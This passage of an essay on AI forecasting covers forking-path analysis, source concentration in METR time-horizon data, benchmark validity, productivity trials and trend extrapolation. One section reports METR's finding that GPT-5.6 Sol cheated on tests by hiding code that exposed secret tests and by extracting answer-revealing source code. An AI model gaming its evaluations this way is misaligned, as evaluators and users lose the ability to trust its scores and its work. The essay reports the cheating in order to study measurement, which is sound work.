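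The size of that gap is uncertain. Fewer than a fifth of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could examine gave a test date, so they usually had to assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. They didn't repeat any tests with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but could not confirm this. Their findings are evidence that the academic literature lags behind the technology, not that sceptics deliberately choose weak models. Whatever the reasons for the lag, a forecaster who treats those papers as describing current AI will underestimate it.

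The threshold for success is also a choice. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a search by Tsoukalas and colleagues over 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. An honest summary could report nine successes (the statements resolved), seven (the problems those statements belonged to), or four (the problems settled beyond dispute). Anyone who fits a trend also has to choose a start date.

Someone choosing among three plausible indicators, three systems, two thresholds and four start dates can run 72 different analyses. If each has a 5% chance of giving a striking result by luck alone, we should expect three or four such results.

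### Forking paths

An analyst who ran all 72 analyses and published the best would know that something was wrong. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe how an analyst who runs only one can have much the same problem. Let y be the data, φ the choices that go into an analysis, and T the result. Someone who fixes φ beforehand computes T(y; φ). Someone who tries everything and reports the best result computes T(y; φ_best(y)), which critics call fishing. Gelman and Loken think most researchers compute T(y; φ(y)), a single analysis whose details they chose after seeing the data and would have chosen differently if the data had been different.

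Researchers accused of fishing for significant results reply, truthfully, that they ran one test. Their decisions about how to analyze the data don't feel like choices to them, because each seems to follow from their theory. Two 2013 psychology papers in the same journal show how much these decisions can vary. Both compared women at fertile and other times of the menstrual cycle. One team counted days 6 to 14 as fertile and compared them with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. One found an effect in women generally, while the other found opposite effects in single and married women. Each result was statistically significant and had a theory to explain it, but neither team had registered its analysis rules in advance.

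The same thing can happen to an analyst who wants to know whether a technology has sped up in the past year. Suppose there are three benchmarks, and each has a 60% chance of showing a jump if progress has sped up and a 20% chance if it hasn't. One of them jumps. The analyst has a good reason to think this benchmark is the most realistic, and writes it up. If the analyst had picked it in advance, the jump would have a likelihood ratio of 3. But the analyst would have had a good reason to pick either of the others if it had jumped instead. The chance that at least one of the three benchmarks jumps is 94% if progress has sped up and 49% if it hasn't (assuming they vary independently), so the ratio is only 1.9.

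The other two benchmarks are evidence too. Each flat line halves the odds of a speed-up (0.4/0.8 = ½). One jump and two flat lines together multiply the odds by 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75, so the complete data count slightly against the analyst's published conclusion. Gelman and Loken in effect ask Bayesian analysts to meet Carnap's requirement of total evidence.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect the data. Gelman and Loken recommend it where new data are easy to collect, and give an example. Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large effect, then repeated their own experiment with fixed rules. They had estimated a more than 99% chance of detecting the effect again, but it didn't appear. Gelman and Loken admit, though, that they could seldom preregister their own work, because their best hypotheses came from looking at the data, and because registering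 a plan means little when everyone already knows the election results.

Technology forecasters have already seen past benchmark scores, so they can't commit in advance to a way of interpreting them. They can still do this for next year's scores by writing down today how they will interpret them.

### A procedure

For example, a forecaster might want to know whether any AI system will solve at least 20 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, for at most $300 each, by the end of 2027. They could collect evidence as follows.

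1. Fix the question and the rule that will settle it. This one is still too vague. If a proof appears in print and a later model learns it in training, does that conjecture count? Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing such conjectures and comparing all models on those that remain. Under that rule the 68 will shrink, and "at least 20" might have to become a percentage. The rule should also give the number of attempts.

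2. List the kinds of evidence to look for before looking. Here they might include scores on this and similar benchmarks, the cost per solution, and how quickly AI has worked through earlier lists of open problems. It helps to have a mechanical rule for choosing benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the release reports of five developers and looks for the tests that several of them chose to report. This prevents the analyst from picking favourites, though not the developers, who decide what goes into a release report.

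3. Record failures and null results as carefully as successes. If a source gives no number of attempts, write "unknown" and calculate with a range, as with the recording above.

4. For every result, log the date of the test, the exact version of the system, the test conditions and the source. The conditions include the harness, which is the software around the model, with its tools, memory and number of attempts. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of the full texts said whether it was on. Detailed logs also make mistakes repairable. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when Epoch tested it, so the harness charged for an older model at about half the rate, and the attempts that reached the $300 limit had really spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom had kept the token counts, which measure how much text the model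 processed, and could work out the true costs afterwards.

5. Group the results that share a source, a set of tasks or a method, and decide how much each one adds to the rest of its group.

6. Find the best case for the opposing view, preferably as its supporters make it. Someone who expects fast progress might look for mathematicians who think that the remaining conjectures need ideas of a different kind, and ask what they would count as evidence.

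7. State what would change the forecast, and by roughly how much. A forecaster might write that if no model has solved more than five by the middle of 2027, the odds will fall by half. This also exposes tests that can only come out one way. For one of their comparisons, Gringras and Salahshoor counted only papers for which a better model from the same family was available, so the gap was bound to be positive. They acknowledge that this comparison can show how large the gap is but not that it exists.

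A forecaster who changes a plan should disclose the change so readers can judge whether it was likely to affect the answer. Gringras and Salahshoor had registered one AI model for extracting data from the papers but switched to a cheaper one, and they list the switch among their deviations.

### An audit of the record

Fabricio Costa set out to forecast milestones in AI and concluded that the public data could not support the forecast. The resulting preprint, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), is an audit of evidence up to 12 August 2026. It covers 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. Costa logged 144 dated events (62 releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 others, such as corrections and field experiments) and recorded a source and a grade for each substantive measurement.

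Costa chose the 62 systems for their historical importance and for the records needed for the planned forecast, so they are not a census or a random sample. Costa lists four known systems that are missing, and private test results are also missing.

The forecast was meant to connect training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system, with time horizon, the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes these horizons. Costa found compute estimates for 43 systems and horizons for 26, but both for only seven.

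The gaps follow a pattern. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. A claim that ten times the compute increases the horizon by a certain amount would therefore depend on seven closed systems released close together. To fill the gaps as if they were random, we would have to assume that companies that keep their compute secret resemble those that don't, and we have no good reason to think so.

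### Fifty-two measurements from one source

Costa then asked where the numbers came from. Of 71 substantive measurements, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. It would be misleading to describe the record as having sixteen sources, even though sixteen appear at least once, because most of the measurements came from one programme.

A better figure comes from squaring each source's share of the measurements and adding up the squares. Economists call the sum a Herfindahl index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. METR's share contributes 0.732² = 0.536. The other 15 sources have only 19 measurements between them and add less than 0.01, so the total is 0.542. The effective number of sources is 1 divided by this total:

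1/0.542 = 1.85.

If k sources had equal shares, each share would be 1/k, the squared shares would add up to k × 1/k² = 1/k, and the formula would give k. The record is therefore about as concentrated as one with slightly fewer than two equal sources.

Some of this concentration comes from the design. Costa needed time horizons for the planned forecast, so METR was bound to feature heavily, and Costa says the percentages describe this record, not the whole literature. The concentration also depends on what counts as one measurement. Costa has METR horizons for 26 systems at two success rates, 50% and 80%, which makes 52 horizons. If those are the 52 measurements, each system appears twice from the same test runs. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 out of 45, or 58%, and raise the effective number of sources to only about 2.9.

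An effective number of sources measures concentration, but the damage depends on how far the errors go together. Take n measurements of a single quantity, all equally accurate, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. Their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent measurements. With r = 0.2, 52 measurements are worth about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/r, which is five. METR measured different systems, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but a shared flaw has a similar effect. If all of METR's tasks were tidier than real work, every horizon would be too long, and a fifty-third would be too long as well. The growth rate might survive, provided that the flaw stretched all the horizons by the same factor.

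Different benchmarks can overlap too. Sha and Zhao applied the same inverse-of-squares formula to the six-score leaderboard, replacing sources with independent directions of variation among the models. One direction accounts for about three quarters of the variation, and the six scores come to about 1.7 effective dimensions. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar exercise with 54 benchmarks, starting with the one least correlated with the others and repeatedly adding the one that overlapped least with those already chosen. Once 12 were chosen, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of them.

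When six benchmarks rank models similarly, each is a useful check on the others, and together they are good evidence about whatever they jointly measure. But they don't show how models do on abilities that none of them measures. A forecaster who treats them as six separate signs of broad progress is counting the same evidence several times.

### When the test changes version

METR has also revised its tests. Seven systems had scores on both version 1.0 and version 1.1, and Costa used them to fit the equation

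log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon).

If β were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Costa estimates β at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a horizon that doubles on the old version grows by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If that estimate is right, a doubling time of six months on the old version would become five months on the new one, without any change in the AI systems. Someone who combined old-version scores for early systems with new-version scores for later ones could see an acceleration that came partly from the change of test.

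Seven systems give only a rough estimate. Leaving out one system at a time gives estimates from 1.126 to 1.275, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 shared systems. Costa also compared MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, on six systems. The slope is 0.976 with scores as log-odds, 1.312 as plain percentages and 1.984 as logarithms. MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options, so there may be no true slope. Choosing a scale after seeing these results is an example of the problem Gelman and Loken call "forking paths".

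Costa asks forecasters to publish most of what goes in the log described above. Costa also asks them to explain how they joined different versions of a benchmark, how they handled missing data, and how they will test their method on known outcomes using rules set in advance.

### Balance and weak evidence

A forecaster who collects evidence on all sides may come to think a question is evenly balanced because each side has an entry. The procedure requires logging both a careful measurement and an anecdote that points the other way. But if the measurement has a likelihood ratio of 20 and the anecdote favours the other side by 1.2, together they favour the measurement's side by 20/1.2, or about 17 to 1.

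*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, would exclude much of the weaker material. It criticizes people who predict the early arrival of artificial general intelligence for relying on stories, home-made models, and results from programming tests that they apply to every other field. It would reserve the word "evidence" for results that have stood up to wider scrutiny and replication. A commenter replied that benchmarks and METR's measurements are evidence, even if not strong evidence, and that the proper response to weak evidence is to shrink the estimates that depend on it.

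The essay is right to exclude results from the wrong field, since faster progress on programming tasks may be no evidence at all about whether AI is close to doing, say, a nurse's job. But excluding evidence that doesn't meet a set standard can also distort the picture. Only six of Costa's 71 measurements came from peer-reviewed publications. The essay doesn't insist on peer review, but replication is a harder test, and its author knew of no replication of METR's study. Leaving such results out is equivalent to giving them a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. A forecaster who thinks the ratio is 1.3 should use that instead. Even ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.1 each would together multiply the odds by about 2.6.

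You can look for the best case for an opposing view without treating that view as just as likely to be true as your own. If the view were true and strong evidence for it were easy to find, its supporters would probably have found some. So when a serious search turns up only weak arguments, that counts against the view, though not by much if the evidence would be hard to get.

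## Does the measure track the capability in question?

By 2018, language models were scoring higher than people on a reading comprehension benchmark, but they were still useless for most tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out. A forecaster who wanted to know when a computer could read a contract and advise on it might have recorded every score on that benchmark and still have been tracking the wrong ability.

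Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability people use it to judge, so it depends on the conclusion they draw. The 2018 scores were a fair guide to whether a model could find an answer in a short passage, which was most of what the questions required, but a poor guide to whether it could do a clerk's job.

Many AI forecasters now rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. METR designed it to have meaning outside the test, which a score of "75% correct" lacks.

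### From test results to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a skilled person from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays people to do many of the tasks, times them, and estimates how long the rest would take. Each AI model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

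The first step fits a curve to one model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time a task takes a person and p is the model's chance of completing it. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

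For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated h at about 12 hours, and its figures imply a β of about 0.6. With these values, the formula predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The curve is so shallow that the model's 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

The second step is to plot log h against each model's release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope, but an error that is larger for newer models does.

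### What "half the time" means

The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate on individual tasks near its horizon can also be far from 50%, and running it again doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

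The person in the definition is also a newcomer. METR's contractors are skilled, but they have never seen the task or the code, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project might finish much sooner.

In January 2026 METR published a list of conclusions that people should not draw from the original paper, written by one of its main authors. A model with a horizon of X hours can't take over all tasks shorter than X, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure horizons at 99% reliability with its present tests. That would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

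Horizons also differ between kinds of work. The same author reports that they are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers fields including self-driving and computer use, often with weaker data, and reports similar exponential trends at very different levels. A forecast about another kind of work can therefore use the same growth rate, with some caution, but not the same number of hours.

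In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every METR task, none involves working with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or carry a penalty for mistakes. He also objects that the people whose completion times METR used as a baseline were a small and unrepresentative group. METR accepts much of this, and has found that the agents it tests do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and its successors have horizons of hours on the same kind of task. That is a real change in what they can do, even if it doesn't show when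 they could replace a colleague.

METR has since tried to reduce the gap by using longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

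### How much depends on the curve

METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. The January author writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how much such figures depend on choices that another careful analyst might have made differently. It began with a mistake of METR's own, a term in the fitting procedure that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the other choices:

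| Choice of analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after correcting the mistake | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The "about 9 h" row is odd because improving the model's results shortens its horizon. The logistic formula makes success on very short tasks almost certain, so even a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, where there are few data points to constrain it, so it crosses 50% later. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the horizon.

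The adjustment for errors matters because METR's time estimates are rough. About 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length. METR is most likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest estimates, and a model that passes a 10-hour task labelled as 20 hours gets credit for 20. METR stresses that the size of the adjustment is very uncertain.

Opus 4.6's time horizon is lower on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude a few research problems that METR had made public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may just be good at that kind of problem, but these few problems still accounted for nearly five hours of its horizon.

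These choices have less effect on the long trend. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 12 hours takes 7.7 doublings, and going to seven hours and 11 minutes takes 6.9. They can matter much more over a few months. The lower figure would remove a large part of Opus 4.6's lead over Opus 4.5, which many people took as a sign that progress had sped up. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reaches the same view from METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is too wide to settle whether the apparent acceleration was real.

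The meaning of a doubling is also debatable. In a discussion of the essay *How to game the METR plot*, one commenter noted that o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 completed about 66%, 70% and 75% of METR's tasks. Measured by task length in hours, that improvement is roughly a tripling. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't come from the logistic curve, since other curves also produce it, but from tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length while the models' plain scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Hours are a sensible scale for measuring the length of jobs that AI can do. But a tripling in hours doesn't show that Opus 4.5 is three times as capable as o3 in general, which the commenter doubted.

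### Running out of hard tasks

A success sets only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a test can't measure the limit of that ability unless it includes tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less.

METR (2026) enlarged the test in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed completing only five of the 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. None is longer than 30 hours. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

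A shallow curve makes the shortage worse. If two models with a β of 0.6 each attempt 20 tasks of equal length, and one passes 12 while the other passes 15, their odds of success are 1.5 and 3. The odds differ by a factor of 2, so the horizons differ by a factor of 2^(1/0.6), or 3.2. Passing three more tasks therefore triples the horizon, although chance alone could easily produce a difference of three tasks.

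According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but none of the six between two and four, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The essay suggests that Anthropic deliberately held back on cybersecurity, which many developers regarded as dangerous. If so, a safety policy shortened the model's horizon, and a developer could lengthen its own model's horizon by training heavily on such contests, even if the model improved at nothing else.

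### One model, three horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. By cheating METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon in three ways from the same runs:

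| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

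How to score a model's cheating depends on what the score is for. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because it can't ship a program that passes a test without working. That rule may be too strict for forecasting the hardest problem the model could solve, since the model might have found a legitimate solution if the shortcut had been closed. Counting cheating as success partly measures how well the model breaks into systems, which is relevant to cybersecurity forecasts and little else. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

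### Faulty tests and helpful software

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. An AI system writes a fix, and automatic tests decide whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that the leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

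These two faults push scores in opposite directions. A model that repairs the bug in its own way can fail a faulty test, while one that has memorized the project's original fix will pass. OpenAI audited the problems where faults were most likely, so 59.4% is far too high an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of it. That hardly mattered when the best models scored 30%. Once models pass most of the sound problems, the faulty ones make up much of what is left, and further gains may come from memory or from guessing what a faulty test requires.

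On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the choice of harness changed the result. On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The standard harness treats all developers' models alike, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' scores. The higher score is closer to what a customer might get using the model with OpenAI's software. Mixing the two kinds of score in one trend line would distort it, just as mixing two versions of a test would.

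### Sixteen developers and their own code

A good test of an indicator's validity is to compare it with people's actual work. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. With AI, the developers took 19% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

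METR began a second study that August with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR did not trust these figures because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept some tasks out of the study. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most.

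The 2025 trial results can be consistent with a chart on which AI could already complete hour-long programming tasks, because the trial and the chart compared AI with different people. Suppose that instructing an AI and checking its work takes 20 minutes, that it succeeds half the time regardless of who uses it, and that after a failure the developer does the task by hand. A newcomer who needs 60 minutes without AI will spend an average of 20 + ½ × 60 = 50 minutes with it, a sixth less. A developer who knows the code and needs only 30 minutes without AI will average 20 + ½ × 30 = 35 minutes with it, a sixth more.

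OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the company's records of its own research to estimate that in October 2026 agents completed, on their own, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to these two figures, with the middle of each range taken on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. A fit to two points is rough, but the result is far below the 11.3 hours that METR's strictest scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Completion rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people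 a lot of time to correct.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes for Google. He finds that horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, but METR had not measured these models, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. He also says an expert can be up to ten times faster than the general programmer whose time METR uses. That could explain most of the gap, but it would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by messier tasks and stricter standards. His evidence is good reason to doubt that the hours on METR's chart describe real work.

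Measuring cost gives yet another result. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which spending on a person or on an AI achieves the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so on larger budgets people still achieved more for the same money.

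### More code, few more programs

A measure can accurately track one stage of the work and still be a poor guide to the final product. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

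1/(1 − f + f/s).

Suppose that 180% more coding activity means coding is 2.8 times as fast, and that coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release. The formula then gives 30% more releases. Design, review and testing make up the other 64% of the work, so even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 56%. The same pattern would appear if the extra code were less useful than the old code, which it might be. The flat downloads fit that explanation too, although people may have no need for more programs. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to measure how time is spent between writing code and releasing it.

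In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* By the formula, both figures could be accurate if the accelerated tasks made up about half of the work. But the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect, so it's more likely that the staff's estimate is too high.

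### Before relying on an indicator

Suppose a software company wants to know when AI agents will be able to fix half of its incoming bug reports without help, and is considering METR's horizon as an indicator. It could test the indicator on 60 bugs that its staff fixed last quarter and logged hours for, by giving them to three models whose horizons METR has measured. Models with longer horizons should fix more of the bugs, and all three should do worse on the bugs that took staff longer. If success doesn't fall with length, a horizon has no meaning for this work. The January author mentions such a case, which he still can't explain. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between a model's success at a job and the job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved.

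The staff should then read some of the results themselves, including failures. If they would reject four of 20 fixes that passed the automatic tests, the true success rate is about a fifth lower than the score. If a fix that failed the tests is correct, the tests need repair before anyone uses them to compare models.

The company can also recalculate the score under other reasonable rules, such as a different harness or a different treatment of cheating. If the forecast moves from 2027 to 2029, the company should plan for that whole range. If the best model already fixes nearly all the longest bugs, the company needs harder ones to see whether the next model is better.

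The most useful check is whether the indicator and the target have moved together before. If the horizon of the company's models quadrupled last year while the share of bugs they fixed without help rose from 10% to 14%, another doubling of the horizon is no reason to expect them to fix half the bugs next year.

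## How far can a few years of improvement be projected?

Suppose an indicator passes those checks and improves by about the same percentage every year, so that its logarithm follows a straight line with some scatter. Even if the line never bends, a projection can be badly wrong, because a few years of data give only a rough estimate of the slope, and an error in the slope throws the projection off further with every year ahead.

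In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how far a forecaster could trust such a trend, then checked the answer against the cost histories of 53 technologies.

### Shocks that stay

In their model, the natural logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the trend, plus a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K. For solar modules the trend is −0.10 a year and K is 0.15, so a typical shock makes the price about 16% higher or 14% lower than the trend alone would have made it.

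In a random walk, shocks accumulate. If a shortage of silicon pushes the price up this year, the forecast fall for next year starts from the new, higher price. The more familiar method is to fit a straight line through all the points and treat each departure from it as temporary, so the price should soon return to the line. METR fits its trend this way. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

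The forecast starts from the latest price and extends the average of the last m yearly changes for τ years. Part of its error comes from the τ new shocks that will arrive over that time. Each has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add, so together they contribute τ × K². The rest comes from past shocks, which distort the estimated slope. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies the slope error by τ and its variance by τ², which contributes K² × τ²/m. The total variance of the forecast error is therefore K² × (τ + τ²/m).

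The forecaster doesn't know K either, and has to estimate it from the same m changes. An estimate from so few changes is sometimes much too low, and the actual errors then look very large beside it. Allowing for this multiplies the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3). In units of the estimated K², the mean squared error is therefore

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

With a K of 0.15, a ten-year price forecast based on five yearly changes is typically off by a factor of 3.2. The calculation starts with 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, which has a square root of 7.7. Multiplying that by K gives a typical error of 1.16 in the natural logarithm of the price, which is the factor of 3.2. With 16 yearly changes, the factor falls to 1.9.

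| Years ahead | Typical error factor, 5 past changes | Typical error factor, 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 2.9 |

If the solar trend continues, the price in ten years will be 37% of today's. With five past price changes, one typical error in either direction gives a range from 12% to 118%, so a price rise would not be very surprising. With 16 changes, the range is 19% to 70%. These ranges are based on root-mean-square errors, which a few very large misses pull up. According to the model, half of the ten-year forecasts based on five changes would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the actual price.

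New shocks cause most of the error when the forecast covers a shorter period than the data. When the forecast covers a longer period, error in the estimated slope contributes more. In a 20-year forecast from five annual changes, the slope error accounts for four fifths of the mean squared error.

More frequent data hardly improve the estimate of the slope. The average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the values in between cancel. Monthly solar prices would give a better estimate of K, but the trend estimated from five years of them would still depend only on the first and last prices. Extra points do help when each measurement is noisy, as METR's are, because they show more precisely where the series began and ended. But they can't make up for a short period, so a dozen AI models released within two years still provide only two years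 of evidence about the pace of progress.

The formula also assumes that each shock is independent of the one before. In practice, good years tend to follow good years, so shocks cancel less often and errors are larger. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this in their solar forecast, which was based on 33 yearly changes. They found a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, compared with about 1% if shocks were independent. The same correction raises the typical error ten years ahead from a factor of about 1.75 to 2.1.

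### Eight thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts, which are forecasts of known outcomes made using only earlier data. Their 53 technologies included transistors, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each technology, they started from every possible year and used the last five yearly changes in cost to project its cost in every later year on record. This gave 8,212 forecasts.

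Forecast errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would have produced. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming a fairly strong correlation between successive shocks, with a coefficient of 0.63. They chose that value to fit the errors, however, and estimates from the individual cost histories averaged only about 0.25. The higher figure may therefore be making up for something else the model leaves out, such as occasional changes in the trend.

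Longer windows gave better forecasts. As the window length m rose from 4 to 16, errors fell about as fast as they would have if each technology had improved at a constant rate. If rates had often changed permanently, older data should have made forecasts worse, and shorter windows should have done better. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in their data, but conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. They could not say whether windows longer than 16 would do better still, because fewer than a third of the technologies had long enough records to test this.

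The number of forecasts makes the test look stronger than it is, because the forecasts overlap and technologies with long histories supply far more of them than those with short ones. The price of American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, or about a third. Farmer and Lafond used simulated histories to allow for the overlap, and they checked that giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall result.

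They also found that faster-improving technologies were noisier. On average,

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in the logarithm of cost).

Milk fell by 0.02 a year and had a K of 0.02. Transistors fell by 0.50 with a K of 0.24, and DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 with a K of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected faster declines to come with a higher K, though they suggest that investments with higher returns may carry higher risk. Whatever the cause, a steep trend is not necessarily dependable.

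### Milk, but not nuclear power

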